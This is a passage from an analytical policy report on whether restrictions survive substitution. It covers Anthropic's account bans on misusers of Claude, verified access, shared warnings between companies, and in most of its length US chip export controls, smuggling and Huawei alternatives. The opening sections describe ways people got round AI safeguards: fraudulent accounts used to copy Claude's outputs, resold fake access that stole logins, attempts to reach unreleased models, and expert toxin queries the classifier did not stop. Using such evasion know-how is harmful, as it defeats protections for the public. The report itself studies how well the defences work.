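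Buyers don't always get the model they paid for. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group advertised cheap Claude access, but sent its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Over ten days, Moonshot sent Claude almost 300,000 requests from customers of its own Kimi models and showed them Claude's answers. It would be wrong to count those customers as having switched from Claude to a Chinese model.

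The block probably still reduces the use of Claude in China substantially, because most people and firms would rather not depend on a seller who may disappear or read their files. But the reduction can't be measured, because nobody knows how many would have bought access openly without the block. Much of the use it prevents is also harmless. When Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found roughly 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

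### Open-weight models as the standing substitute

An account ban can't stop someone from running an open-weight model on their own computers. In three of Anthropic's cases, the banned group still had tools that didn't depend on Claude.

The clearest example of a ban that came after the tool was built is a surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service, designed to monitor about 25 million SIM cards. A consultant used Claude to design and write the software, but the finished system runs on local models. Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant from developing it further with Claude but did not affect the system already in use. Before they were banned, a Chinese defence researcher had connected targeting software to a model on an internal network, and a weapons group in Yemen had built simulation tools that worked offline. The timing of these bans mattered more than the availability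 of a substitute, since an earlier ban would have left each user with less working software.

The best open-weight models come from China. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed leading American models by an average of about seven months, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and policy. This is only a rough guide to how far open-weight models trail, because some Chinese models are closed and an average over many abilities can hide a much larger gap in a particular ability.

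Copying Claude through fraudulent accounts can shrink the gap for everyone. Alibaba has published the weights of many Qwen models, and when a company releases a model trained on Claude's answers, people who never had a Claude account can use the abilities it gained from them. Anthropic adds that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the copy. So failing to enforce one ban can raise *q* for all the others.

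### "They would only use another model"

People often argue that banning a user is pointless because the user will go to another model, and this is largely right for work that many models can do. The Kenyan account asked Claude for batches of 50 political posts, which an open-weight model from years ago could have written. OpenAI said in October 2025 that the offenders it caught were adding AI to old methods to work faster and were not gaining new abilities. If so, losing one model would barely affect them, and even losing all of them would only slow them down.

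The behaviour of the most determined users counts against the argument, though. Alibaba and Moonshot make some of the best open-weight models in the world, yet they ran thousands of false accounts to reach Claude. A Russian-speaking criminal group tried more than a dozen ways to access an unreleased Claude model and failed every time. People don't usually go to such trouble for something they can replace for free. These efforts suggest that the alternatives were worse for the users' purposes, but they don't show how much less harm the users would do with a weaker model.

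How much a seven-month lag protects people depends on how long the banned user needs the ability. Suppose a banned group wants to do something for two years, and open-weight models can't do it at all for the first seven months and then do it perfectly. The ban prevents 7/24, or about 29 percent, of the activity. If the group had to finish within six months, the ban prevents all of it. If the group needs to do something only once, such as obtain dangerous instructions, and has no deadline, the ban only delays it.

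The delay is more useful if software makers spend it repairing flaws. Anthropic describes a group in China whose automated research found more than a dozen possible new software flaws in a month. If such a group has to wait seven months for a better model, software makers who already have access to one as good can use that time to find and repair the flaws the group would find with it. If they don't, most of those flaws will still be there when the group gets the model.

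A ban also stops the company from seeing what the user is doing. After the biology platform returned, Anthropic learned from its new activity that the virus research had gone beyond a funding proposal. If the platform's operator had moved entirely to an open-weight model, Anthropic would have learned nothing more. This is a reason for investigators to find out what they can before they close an account, although the user keeps getting help while they investigate.

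### Shared warnings between companies

Anthropic found the Kenyan account because OpenAI told it about a repeat offender. It also passed details of the dating-app network to the companies whose models the network used for other tasks, and it shares technical signs of copying with rival laboratories and cloud providers. The House committee wants Congress to fund a centre where AI companies would exchange such information.

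Suppose five companies offer equally good models, and each independently has a 60 percent chance of catching a given offender. If each company acts only on what it detects itself, all five must catch the offender to cut off access to all five models, which has about an 8 percent chance of happening. If all five close the offender's accounts whenever any one of them catches the offender, the chance rises to about 99 percent.

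Mistakes spread in the same way. If each company wrongly flags one innocent user in 1,000, about one in 200 would lose access to every model instead of one. Companies can avoid some of this by treating a warning as a reason to investigate. In the Kenyan case, Anthropic made its own inquiry before it removed the account.

Shared warnings work only if companies can recognise the same person behind different accounts, and only companies that take part receive them. The biology platform sent its questions to whichever model would answer them, so one permissive company could undo much of what the others achieved. Shared warnings do not cover open-weight models, though a user forced to switch to them has at least lost the seven months.

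### Verified access

In two of Anthropic's biology cases, researchers used Claude to study or redesign toxins, and the classifier hardly intervened. It was working as intended, because it is meant to keep novices from known biological weapons, and these users were experts working on new compounds that could become medicines or poisons. No filter could tell from the requests alone whether a user wanted a medicine or a poison. Anthropic concluded that it can safely offer its most advanced biological abilities only to verified users.

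A verified-access programme applies the allowlist to people. It excludes everyone who hasn't shown who they are, so a new false name isn't enough to get a banned user back in, whereas a company that relies on bans has to recognise each offender every time they return. The early record is good. Anthropic had seen no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, neither of which is open to the general public, in a period when attempts to copy other Claude models involved well over 150 million exchanges. However, both had been available for only a few months, and the company can report only the attempts it notices.

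Such a programme also turns away honest people who can't prove their purpose, such as a scientist at a little-known institute or in a blocked country. A respectable employer is also weaker evidence of a safe purpose than it seems. The bird flu researcher worked in what Anthropic calls a credible institutional setting, and many of the biology platform's customers were virologists with university or military posts. Criminal groups have begun to look for ways into restricted models through trusted-access programmes and the outside firms that test models, so a company has to keep checking what verified users do.

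## Chip export rules and the lawful ways around them

Export controls on AI chips apply at an earlier stage than account bans, because they limit the hardware companies use to train and run models. Since October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security has rewritten its rules for China several times, often to close lawful alternatives to what the previous version had blocked. Smugglers broke the rules, but Nvidia and many Chinese companies found lawful ways to keep trading.

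### Slower connections

The first rule required a licence to send China any chip that reached both of two limits. One was a computing-speed score of 4,800, which the Bureau calculates by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992. The other limit was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for exchanging data with other chips.

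The rule covered only chips that reached both limits, so a chip that fell below either one was not covered. Within about a month Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 GB/s. In March 2023 it made a similar change to the newer H100 to produce the H800. Both kept the original chips' full computing speed for AI work. The table compares them with two later chips. TPP is total processing performance, the Bureau's speed score.

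| Chip | TPP | Connection speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4,800 |

A slow connection matters most when many chips train one model together, since they have to keep exchanging results. Good software can recover part of the loss. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s, using programs written for the slower connection. The fraction of the blocked effect that the substitute delivers, *q*, was about 1 for work that fits on one chip. It was lower for large training runs, but how much lower is unknown because nobody has published results for the same run on both chips.

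### Performance density and memory

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the rule a year later. It dropped the connection-speed test, so a data-centre chip with at least 4,800 TPP needed a licence whatever its connection speed. That ended lawful sales of the A800 and H800.

With this change alone, Nvidia could have divided a powerful chip into several smaller ones, each below 4,800 TPP, for customers to connect again. The Bureau therefore added a test of *performance density*, a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. A data-centre chip with at least 1,600 TPP needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. A lower tier covered chips with at least 2,400 TPP and a density of 1.6, or at least 1,600 TPP and a density of 3.2. Sellers had to notify the Bureau before sending these lower-tier chips to China, and the Bureau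 could then require a licence.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, falls just below the lower tier. Its TPP of 2,368 is too low to meet the first of those two tests, and its density of 2.9 (TPP divided by its area of 814 square millimetres) is too low to meet the second.

Neither test covered memory speed. When a language model writes, the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each new piece of text, and this often takes longer than the calculation. An H20 had 15 percent of an H100's computing speed, so *q* for training was about 0.15. For writing limited purely by memory speed, *q* was 4,000/3,350, or about 1.2. If every buyer had used one H20 in place of each H100, the rule would have cut their training capacity by 85 percent and raised their writing capacity by about 20 percent. Writing capacity became more important as companies released models that write out long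 chains of reasoning before they answer. A rich buyer could also make up the lost training speed by buying nearly seven H20s for each H100.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed an export licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and orders it could no longer use. In July, Nvidia said the government had promised to grant the licences.

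### Faster chips on conditions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the rules further. Since 15 January 2026, the Bureau has reviewed applications to export chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chips have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The H200 qualifies, although its TPP is more than three times the 2022 limit and almost seven times that of the H20.

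A set of conditions replaced the strict performance limits. An independent American laboratory must test the chips before export, and the seller must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s at home, for example, it could send at most 200,000 to China. Those would have as much computing speed as 1.3 million H20s, so the cap is generous, but it does limit the total. The earlier performance limits applied only to individual chips and did not restrict how many a company could buy.

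The easier review applies only to chips sent from the United States to users in China or Macau. A Chinese company that wants H200s for a site in Malaysia still faces a presumption of denial.

### Subsidiaries abroad

The 2022 rule depended on a chip's destination, so Chinese companies could still buy through subsidiaries in other countries. The Bureau closed this route on 17 November 2023 by requiring sellers to get a licence before supplying any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chips were going.

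A drafting change later put the requirement in doubt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued its AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and moved the existing requirement for the most powerful chips into it. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and exporters eventually asked whether the older requirement had gone too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, stated that the older requirement had applied all along.

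For a year, a seller could therefore argue that supplying a Chinese subsidiary in Singapore needed no licence. The guidance gives no estimate of how many chips were sold on that basis. It let genuine data-centre operators keep using chips they already had "until further notice", so it mainly affected new sales.

### Renting instead of buying

Instead of founding a subsidiary, a Chinese company could more simply pay someone else's data centre in a neighbouring country to run its work.

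US controls apply to exports, which for hardware means crossing a border or changing hands abroad. When an engineer in Shanghai sends a job over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia, the chips don't move or change owners. The Bureau concluded in January 2009 that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its rules, and repeated this in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. Both opinions predate the rush to train large language models but still held when the Bureau began restricting AI chips.

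Remote access gave Chinese companies better hardware than any chip redesigned for them. They could use the B300, one of Nvidia's most advanced products, at full speed, so *q* was about 1 for computing power. The drawbacks were the supplier's profit margin, the trouble of moving data abroad, and the risk that a supplier or government would cut off access.

Nobody seems to know how much they rented. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule against the practice, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives no figure. ("Super intelligence" is the current administration's official term for AI.) The trade was lawful, and is hard to count, because no chip enters China and no seller has to apply for a licence. The research firm SemiAnalysis uses trade statistics to estimate how many restricted chips reach China, but its figures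 leave out chips sold to Malaysian companies and rented remotely (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026, *No Red Flags*).

Indirect evidence suggests that the trade was large. *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that in early November 2026 Nvidia told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China. The limit would change little unless some of these companies got around half or more of their revenue from Chinese customers.

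### The rule of November 2026

According to Wang (2026), in *US weighs limits on China's access to chips in overseas data centers*, the US government had been considering limits on overseas rental since at least August. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or any other country under a US arms embargo. The Bureau decides applications case by case.

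"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals about 760 *H100-equivalents*, which measure computing capacity as a number of H100 chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million hours of chip time, so 760 chips of that speed would need roughly five months to repeat it. The threshold therefore leaves room for research, small services and even training a model that was good by 2024 standards, but it would be very restrictive for a company at the frontier.

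The threshold also applies to "linked data centres", so a data centre cannot avoid it by dividing the work among several buildings that share it as a single system. If chips were imported for one set of customers, the operator needs a licence to bring in Chinese tenants later, even if it had no part in the original export. These provisions block easy substitutes in advance, much as the policing guide on displacement advises planners to do.

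The rule also requires sellers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which the Bureau considers unusually likely to pass chips on. This applies whoever the data centre's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, which *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes as monthly.

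The other main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that shops and social networks show their users. The Bureau considers these harmless. But the chips that run these systems can also train or run a language model, so the exemption works as intended only if somebody checks how the data centre uses them.

The rule also affects chips that companies design for themselves and have made in foreign factories. Those factories must presume that an advanced chip is controlled unless they can show otherwise. The Bureau has removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption for designers in countries that need a licence. Governments that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter controls.

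Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The public can comment until 19 January, and the Bureau may still change the terms. Morrison Foerster calls some of the Bureau's statements about earlier deployments "contestable", so companies may dispute whether rentals they thought lawful were lawful when they were made.

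### The first weeks

Suppliers reacted more strongly than the rule required. According to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, chip sellers told some cloud companies that they would provide nothing if *any* capacity went to Chinese firms. Under Nvidia's own much looser limit, weeks earlier, a cloud company could have earned 49 percent of its revenue from Chinese customers. If the company had 10,000 H100-equivalents and those customers used a matching share, they would have had 4,900, more than six times the new rule's threshold.

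Nvidia then told manufacturers including Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping servers with its chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply. Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026) reports that it was unclear whether the halt was temporary. The halt also stopped orders from customers with no Chinese tenants, much as Anthropic's shutdown of Mythos and Fable cut off American users along with foreign ones.

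Some planned rental business has evidently collapsed. Stan (2026) reported in *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that sellers have put on the market thousands of B300s meant for data centres serving Chinese companies. The president of GPU Mart, a marketplace for AI equipment, attributed the surge in listings directly to the rule. Data centres in Asia are offering spare capacity to American customers, and rental prices have dipped. Nanos and colleagues mention reports that banks have suspended loans for related projects.

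Five thousand B300s would equal more than 10,000 H100s in computing power, so even a sale at the low end of "thousands" would be several data centres' worth under the new threshold. If these chips go to customers elsewhere, Chinese companies lose that future supply. Nvidia might not lose much, because its then interim chief executive, Colette Kress, expected demand to keep far exceeding supply.

None of this yet measures how much computing power Chinese companies have lost. The data centres they already rented from can serve them until February, and licences may allow some to continue after that. Some of the resold chips could also return to Chinese users illegally.

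### The best substitute lasted longest

| Lawful route | When it was open | What a Chinese buyer lost |
|---|---|---|
| A800 | November 2022 to October 2023 | A third of the connection speed |
| H800 | March to October 2023 | More than half of the connection speed |
| Purchase by a foreign subsidiary | October 2022 to November 2023, then disputed from May 2025 to May 2026 | No chip speed, but the chips stayed abroad |
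| H20 | Early 2024 to April 2025, with licences promised from July 2025 | 85 percent of the H100's computing speed, but no memory speed |
| Renting abroad | October 2022 to November 2026 | No chip speed, but access depended on a foreign supplier |

The Bureau stopped sales of the redesigned chips after periods ranging from seven months to a little over a year. Renting lasted four years, even though it gave Chinese companies the best hardware. This may be partly because a redesigned chip is easy to notice. Nvidia gave each one a name and a specification, so anybody could see that it fell just under the limits, while rentals left no such evidence. Restricting rentals also meant narrowing a legal position that the Bureau had held since 2009 and imposing new duties on data centres in friendly countries.

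Nvidia could also respond much faster than the Bureau. The A800 was ready about a month after the first rule because it was an existing chip with a slower connection, and the Bureau took almost a year to close the gap. The H20 likewise began as an H100 with much of its computing capacity turned off. When a substitute takes weeks to make and a new rule takes a year, there will be an open gap most of the time, even if the rule-maker eventually finds every one.

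Nvidia found lawful substitutes under both rules. The H800, sold under the 2022 rule, kept all of the H100's computing speed, while the H20, sold under the 2023 rule, kept 15 percent. So the 2023 rule achieved more, at least for training, and counting successful workarounds would miss that difference.

Over the same period the rules came to target more directly the effect they were meant to prevent. In 2022 the Bureau tested two features of a chip. In 2023 it added a test for density, which made it harder to assemble the same power from smaller parts, and began to consider who owned the buyer. In 2026 it capped the number of H200s and then restricted access to computing power itself, whoever owned the chips. This last restriction resembles the rule in the file-transfer experiment that covered every tool able to write into the vendor's folder. But the old feature tests still apply, because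 the new licence requirement covers only chips on the Bureau's control list. Progress was also uneven, since the January 2026 rule made far more powerful chips available inside China ten months before the November rule restricted renting them outside it.

### Routes that remain

Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may build data centres inside the United States and use them from abroad, which leaves a large route open. Export rules do not apply, because the chips stay in the country where their seller is based. American officials could, however, inspect or close such a data centre far more easily than one in Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues expect more legislation, and one of the bills they list, the Remote Access Security Act, would bring remote access under the export-control law.

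Chinese companies can also rent computing power below the threshold. Separate small sites are poorly suited to training one very large model, because the chips must communicate constantly, and sites that communicate this way count as linked. They are much better suited to running finished models, because each site can serve its own users. As with the H20, the gap could matter little for training but a good deal for everyday use.

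The remaining lawful way to get Nvidia hardware inside China is to buy chips made to satisfy the export rules, and this was already becoming difficult before the rule appeared. Downing (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that compliant cards and overseas rentals were both running short. If so, a company that loses its rented chips cannot simply buy chips instead, and the two restrictions together should achieve more than either would if the other route were fully open.

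Computing power is only one way to obtain a capable model. A company short of chips has more reason to train on the answers of somebody else's model, as Alibaba did with Claude's, and chip rules don't cover this kind of training.

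## Smuggling, Chinese chips and the net effect on computing power

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought restricted chips with the computing power of about 660,000 H100s into China, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. The 90 percent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate equals about a third of all AI computing power in China and 3 percent of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would provide more than half of China's computing power. The estimate covers only hardware that physically entered the country, not chips that Chinese companies rented abroad.

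### Two estimates of the same trade

Smugglers have to divert chips from the lawful supply chain and then sell them in China, so the researchers estimated the trade once from the diversions and once from the sales.

The *diversion* estimate starts from twelve cases, reported in indictments and press investigations, in which chips allegedly went missing. They involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents, and two companies, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for nearly 90 percent of that computing power. The researchers lowered the total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then raised it for undiscovered smuggling. They assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of the trade, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). The result was 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 180,000 to 1.6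 million.

The detection rate, meaning the share of the trade that investigators found, is little more than an informed guess. Epoch AI gives its range as 10 to 80 percent in the main text and 10 to 60 percent in a note. As a rough illustration, if 130,000 of the alleged H100-equivalents reached China, the total would be 1.3 million at a detection rate of 10 percent, 520,000 at 25 percent and about 160,000 at 80 percent.

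The *resale* estimate starts from the market inside China, where selling these chips is legal and sellers can advertise. In 2024, reporters for two American newspapers each found between 70 and 100 sellers. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by about 200 to 12,000 chips a year each, then added an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

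The combined estimate comes from averaging random draws from the two distributions. Both have long upper tails, so the combined median of 660,000 is close to the higher estimate. The combined range is narrower than either original range, and probably too narrow, because the two methods share some evidence. An error in one newspaper investigation could push both estimates in the same direction.

### Earlier estimates

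The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had estimated smuggling for 2024. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an article in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, added an estimate for 2025. The table compares their median estimates with Epoch AI's.

| Year | Chips, earlier estimate | Chips, Epoch AI | H100-equivalents, earlier estimate | H100-equivalents, Epoch AI |
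|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (CNAS) | 136,000 | 169,000 | 103,000 | 159,000 |
| 2025 (ChinaTalk) | 216,000 | 280,000 | 312,000 | 480,000 |

The estimates differ more in computing power than in the number of chips because Epoch AI assumed that newer models made up a larger share of smuggled chips. Each median lies well within the other estimates' ranges, but this agreement is weaker support than it seems because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

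All of these figures depend on what becomes public. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Supermicro allegations appeared.

### Allegations and newer evidence

US prosecutors accuse several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips through a front company. The indictment alleges that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the servers eventually went there. Epoch AI therefore counted between half and all of the $2.5 billion as reaching China. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

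The evidence against Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, is weaker. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves the 50,000 that are allegedly missing. EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang to Face Congress Over Megaspeed Probe* (2026) notes that public records do not establish any illegal diversion. Excluding Megaspeed would cut the total computing power covered by the allegations by about 40 percent.

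Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in a written statement that Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’*). After 11 hours of questioning in the House, Huang conceded that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China but said that the company hadn't known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). A senior House Republican said Huang had "recanted" (Curi, 2026, *Willful blindness*). Senators from both parties pressed Huang on Megaspeed again on 3 December (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang's concession makes it hard to deny that smuggling happens, but it doesn't show that Megaspeed took part.

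C4ADS (2026), an American nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched official documents for chips mentioned by name. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, and that most of these buyers had ties to the government and the defence industry. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together the purchases and shipments were worth about $15 million, or 0.6 percent of the sum in the Supermicro case. These findings confirm that the trade continued into 2026, but they barely help to estimate its size.

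SemiAnalysis gives a much higher estimate of the trade. Nanos and colleagues write that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have reached China. An H100 uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server, so 1.5 gigawatts would power about 1.1 million H100s. If most of the chips were the newer, more efficient B200s, the total would be nearer 2 million H100-equivalents. The 1.1 million figure is compatible with Epoch AI's median, because smuggling at the 2025 rate would have raised the total to about that number by December 2026.

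SemiAnalysis has published only part of the data behind its figure. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending to China. Taiwan lists the country it ships a server to, while China lists the country where it was made, so servers that pass through Malaysia or Indonesia create a gap. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, but those arriving through these two countries average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which Nanos and colleagues regard as a sign of AI hardware. They estimate the trade visible in public statistics at $11 billion or more in 2026. Customs records don't show which chips the servers contain.

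### When the H20 was unavailable

From April to July 2025, the US government restricted the H20, a weaker chip Nvidia had designed to satisfy earlier rules. If buyers replaced it with smuggled chips, smuggling should have risen during those months. The Financial Times reported that smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China in that period, about $400 million of it through one seller. Epoch AI estimates that $1 billion corresponds to about 24,000 chips, with the combined computing power of about 44,000 H100s.

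However, no comparable figure exists for the months before the restriction, and Epoch AI's model can't supply one because it assumes that the largest sellers handled more chips while the H20 was unavailable. Nvidia's much more powerful B200 was also becoming widely available at the time. Between 2024 and 2025, the estimated number of smuggled chips rose by two thirds, and the average computing power of each chip rose by about 80 percent. Much of the threefold rise in smuggled computing power could therefore have come from smugglers switching to more powerful chips.

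Demand for smuggled chips seemed to fall after the US government lifted its restriction on the H20 in July, which offers some support for substitution. China then limited H20 imports, and nobody knows whether smuggling recovered.

Even if all of the reported smuggling was new, it replaced only part of what the restriction removed. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese companies had been buying about 300,000 H20s a quarter. Together, these had the computing speed of 45,000 H100s, almost the same as the chips reportedly smuggled. But the H20's strength was its memory speed, which matters most for running finished models, and the smuggled chips' combined memory speed was only about an eighth as high. Chinese companies that had bought H20s to run models would have needed something else, such as Huawei chips or rented capacity.

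The restriction stopped a large trade. Nvidia sold no H20s in China in the quarter after the restriction, and its total H20 sales fell by $4 billion, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

### What smuggled chips cost

Black-market prices give a rough measure of the burden of substitution. Epoch AI estimates that resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times what the manufacturer charges, though individual deals varied. One seller received $103 million for about 2,000 chips that would have cost about $50 million from the manufacturer, while another received $230 million for 4,800 chips that would have cost $180 million.

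A smuggled chip is as fast as a legal one, so *q*, the fraction of the blocked effect that smuggling delivers, is about 1 for a buyer with plenty of money. A buyer with a fixed budget gets half to two thirds as many chips at those markups, so *q* is 0.5 to 0.67. *q* may be lower for very large installations, because Nvidia won't service smuggled hardware and other engineers may struggle to repair it.

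Despite high markups, smuggled chips provided computing power at a lower price than the H20, the lawful alternative. China's H20 imports cost nearly $18 billion for about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or $82,000 each. The smuggled chips in the Financial Times report cost about $23,000 per H100-equivalent. A company that wanted to train a model therefore had a strong financial reason to buy smuggled chips even while the H20 was still on sale. For running models, where memory speed matters more, the H20 was about half the price of smuggled chips.

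Regulators can use the markup on smuggled chips to judge enforcement without knowing how many chips cross the border. If demand stays the same and the markup rises, smuggling has become harder. If fines rose tenfold and the markup stayed at 50 percent, the increase would probably have changed little.

### Huawei as the slower substitute

Chinese companies can also buy chips designed in China, mostly by Huawei. Huawei's output is growing but remains small. In a later report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million chips. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, just under 4 percent of Nvidia's 23 million. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the computing speed of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

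The Ascend does better on memory. The version with faster memory roughly matches the H100's memory speed, and at the $20,000 price Epoch AI assumes, it may offer as much memory speed per dollar as Nvidia's B300. A buyer who needs to run models might therefore lose little by switching to Huawei, if Huawei could make enough of these chips.

Much of this domestic production has depended on foreign parts. SemiAnalysis estimates that TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that also makes Nvidia's chips, supplied 2.9 million dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) for Ascend chips. US rules barred TSMC from making such dies for Huawei, but companies acting on Huawei's behalf reportedly placed the orders, exploiting another gap in the controls. ChinaTalk counted about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which need one die each, and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs, which need two. TSMC's supply could have covered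 all 1.9 million dies in these chips, although Chinese factories also made some of them.

Memory is now the tighter limit. Powerful AI chips use high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory dies. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the US restricted them in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 will use high-bandwidth memory made in China, and half will use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, or 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output. Smuggling in ten times that much memory, which Epoch AI considers implausible, would raise the share to only 11 percent.

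The theory of slow adjustment predicts that substitution grows as producers have more time to adjust. However, while Huawei is growing, Nvidia is improving faster, so Huawei's chips could get better every year and still become worse substitutes for the newest American ones. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

Huawei's software is another obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but couldn't complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese chips have done better at running finished models. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, they already run popular models and have begun to be used in training. So *q* for Ascend chips depends on the task, and it has probably risen since DeepSeek's attempt.

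### Getting more from each chip

A laboratory that can't get more chips can look for methods that need fewer. In written testimony to the House Select Committee on the CCP, Chan describes efficiency as a main aim of Chinese laboratories and attributes this focus partly to export controls. Chinese start-ups also have far less capital than American companies, so they would have reason to economise even without the controls.

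Whether efficiency counts as a substitute depends on what the controls are for. Suppose a new method cuts the computing power needed to train a model by two thirds. A Chinese laboratory with 100,000 chips can then do what used to take 300,000. This undoes much of the restriction if the goal was to keep China from training a model with a particular ability. The method matters less if the goal was to keep American laboratories ahead, because they can adopt it too once it is public and still have more chips. Only methods that Chinese laboratories keep to themselves, or that suit weaker chips especially well, narrow the relative gap.

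### The net effect on China's computing power

ChinaTalk added up the computing power available to Chinese companies and got 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about an eighth of the chips that leading designers had made worldwide. Another writer for the newsletter estimated the total from what Chinese models would need and got nearly the same number.

| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90 percent range |
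|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought lawfully | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The net effect also depends on how much computing power China would have had without controls, which no one can observe. Nvidia told investors in 2023 that sales to China and other restricted countries of products the new rules covered had made up 20 to 25 percent of its data-centre revenue. If Chinese companies would have had a quarter of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents without controls, that would be 5 million.

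Nearly everything they acquired after October 2022 came through routes that the rules had not yet closed or through smuggling. As an approximation, we can attribute all 2.8 million to substitution. Then *s* × *q* is 2.8/5, or 0.56, and the net reduction is 44 percent. The next table repeats the calculation under other assumptions.

| China's share of world computing power without controls | If China has 1.8 million | If China has 2.8 million | If China has 4.8 million |
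|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent (3 million) | 40% | 7% | −60% |
| 25 percent (5 million) | 64% | 44% | 4% |
| 35 percent (7 million) | 74% | 60% | 31% |

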